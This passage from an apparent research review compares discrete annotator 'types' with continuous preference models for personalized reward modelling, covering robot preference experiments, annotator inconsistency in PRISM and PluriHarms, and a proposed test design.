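| Selection of data | On Community Alignment, people with many comparisons | Contested pairs on suitable questions | No filter for disagreement |
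| People tested | Mostly those in the training data, plus 60 new ones | New people | Both |
| Gain over a shared reward | None | None outside the margin of error | 1.7 points on PRISM |

Retraining the base model could let it learn features that separate annotators, which would help VRF but not RBD. Retraining alone isn't enough, because VPL used the same retrained model as VRF and still did worse than a single reward. Selecting contested pairs lowers every method's accuracy, so 58 per cent in one study isn't necessarily worse than 60 per cent in another.

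None of these results favours types, because none of the three studies tested a pure type model. PAL, whose prototypes come closest to types, came second to VRF on PRISM, but its lead over LoRe was smaller than one standard deviation of LoRe's accuracy across runs.

### Pooling judgements when data are scarce

The best recent evidence for types when each person gives few judgements comes from simulated robots. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 30 artificial users who judge short clips of a walking or running robot as good or bad. Each user has weights on three features, such as stability and energy use. The weights are non-negative and sum to one but can otherwise take any values, so most users are not pure types. In the first experiment, every user judged 50 clips.

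PREC uses hard clustering, but each group's model also gives a weight of 5 per cent to judgements from users in other groups. This stops a small group's model from fitting its few judgements too closely. A network that processes the robot's movements learns beforehand from unlabelled clips, so errors in the judgements don't affect it.

Pooling data across users also improved the grouping. The researchers compared PREC with a method that first estimates each user's weights separately and then clusters them. With five groups, the silhouette coefficient, calculated from the users' true weights, was 0.54 for PREC and 0.27 for the alternative. The alternative did worse even though it had access to the three true features, because its estimates for individual users were too noisy to group well.

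The researchers then trained a robot controller for each group and measured how well it suited the group's members. They gave users 50 or 100 clips each, depending on the robot. PREC with three or five groups produced higher satisfaction than the alternatives, both on average and among the worst-off 30 per cent of users. The alternatives included a separate model for each user, one model for everyone, and VPL. PREC mostly kept its advantage when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the judgements.

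On one robot, the researchers varied the number of judgements per user from 10 to 500. PREC did much better than individual models with 10 to 50 judgements per user, but individual models produced the highest average satisfaction with 500. Bonhomme and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for a continuous population.

The experiment shows that pooling data across people helps, but it doesn't show that they must be grouped into types. A low-rank model also pools data, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. VPL shares information between users too, but the version tested here was adapted from pairwise comparisons to single clips. PREC also benefited from its pretrained network. On the robot with the 500-judgement test, replacing this network with an ordinary one lowered average satisfaction from 0.77 to 0.64. At least one rival method used the robot's raw positions and actions. Real people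 may also be less consistent than simulated users, even when errors are added to the simulated judgements.

### Answers without a preference

Some disagreement between annotators may reflect no preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into "non-attitudes", a political science term for the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. These answers often change when researchers ask the same people again later.

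A search of PRISM, a preference dataset, found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent). Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so a change of score could be justified. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

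The researchers then classified 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, in which the prompt, response and chatbot were all identical:

| Explanation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 32% |
| Error, such as misreading the task | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 57 per cent figure applies only to cases that were already inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4 per cent of the 683 pairs, although the other 92 inconsistent pairs were not classified. The classification also depended partly on content, because a greeting gives people little reason to prefer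 one score to another. It is therefore weak evidence of how often people lack opinions on contested subjects.

Inconsistency can still affect conclusions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. Part of the relationship could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't easily identify inconsistent annotators in advance.

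Both descriptions have trouble with annotators who answer at random. A type model may group them into their own type, while a continuous model tends to place them near zero, alongside people with consistently weak preferences. Neither model can represent someone who has no opinion about greetings but firm opinions about politics, unless its features distinguish the two subjects.

Random answers also limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose that annotators make the same choice on a fraction a of comparisons when they see them again, that their answers are independent, and that their tastes haven't changed. Then even perfect knowledge of everyone's choice probabilities would predict at most

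½ + √[(a − ½)/2]

of their choices. If people repeat 80 per cent of their choices, the limit is 89 per cent, and if they repeat 60 per cent, it is 72 per cent. An accuracy of 67 per cent leaves much more room for personalization in the first case than in the second. Datasets would need repeated comparisons to show which case applies.

### What a direct comparison would require

Of the experiments on judgements of text discussed here, only Park and colleagues' compared clusters with individual weights on the same real people, and it had five annotators. A larger test should use the same base model for both descriptions and give them about the same number of parameters. With responses represented by 4,096 numbers, four types need 16,387 parameters. A normal distribution confined to three dimensions needs 16,381, so the two models would differ almost entirely in where they allow annotators to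 be. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the annotators into groups for training, for choosing penalties and for testing, so that no test annotator influences the fitted models.
2. Fit a single reward, a model with four types and the normal model to the training group.
3. Reveal 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and then 50 answers from each test annotator, and use Bayes' rule to update the type probabilities or the estimated position.
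4. After each stage, predict the same set of hidden choices, averaging over any remaining uncertainty about the annotator.
5. Repeat the predictions using answers from a different annotator, to separate knowledge of the individual from knowledge of the population.

A comparison should report accuracy for each number of answers observed per annotator, because a model with discrete types may predict better than a continuous one after two answers and worse after fifty. It should also report the average log-probability of the held-out choices, which penalizes a model that confidently assigns an in-between annotator to the wrong type. A mixture of normals would be a useful fourth model.

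Existing datasets may be large enough. If two models predict different winners for 10 per cent of comparisons, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at the 5 per cent significance level requires about 7,800 held-out choices, or more if answers from the same person are related. PRISM provided twice that number for RBD, but its participants gave too few comparisons for the later stages, which would need people like those in the Community Alignment sample. The models would need little computing power. Once Eldagla and colleagues had stored the numbers representing each response, fitting RBD to 200 people took about three minutes without a graphics processor.

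Researchers should also run the same procedure on two simulated populations of annotators, one drawn from four types and the other from a continuous distribution, with differences between annotators as weak as those in real data. If the procedure can't distinguish these populations, a tie between the two models on real annotators would be weak evidence about which description is correct.
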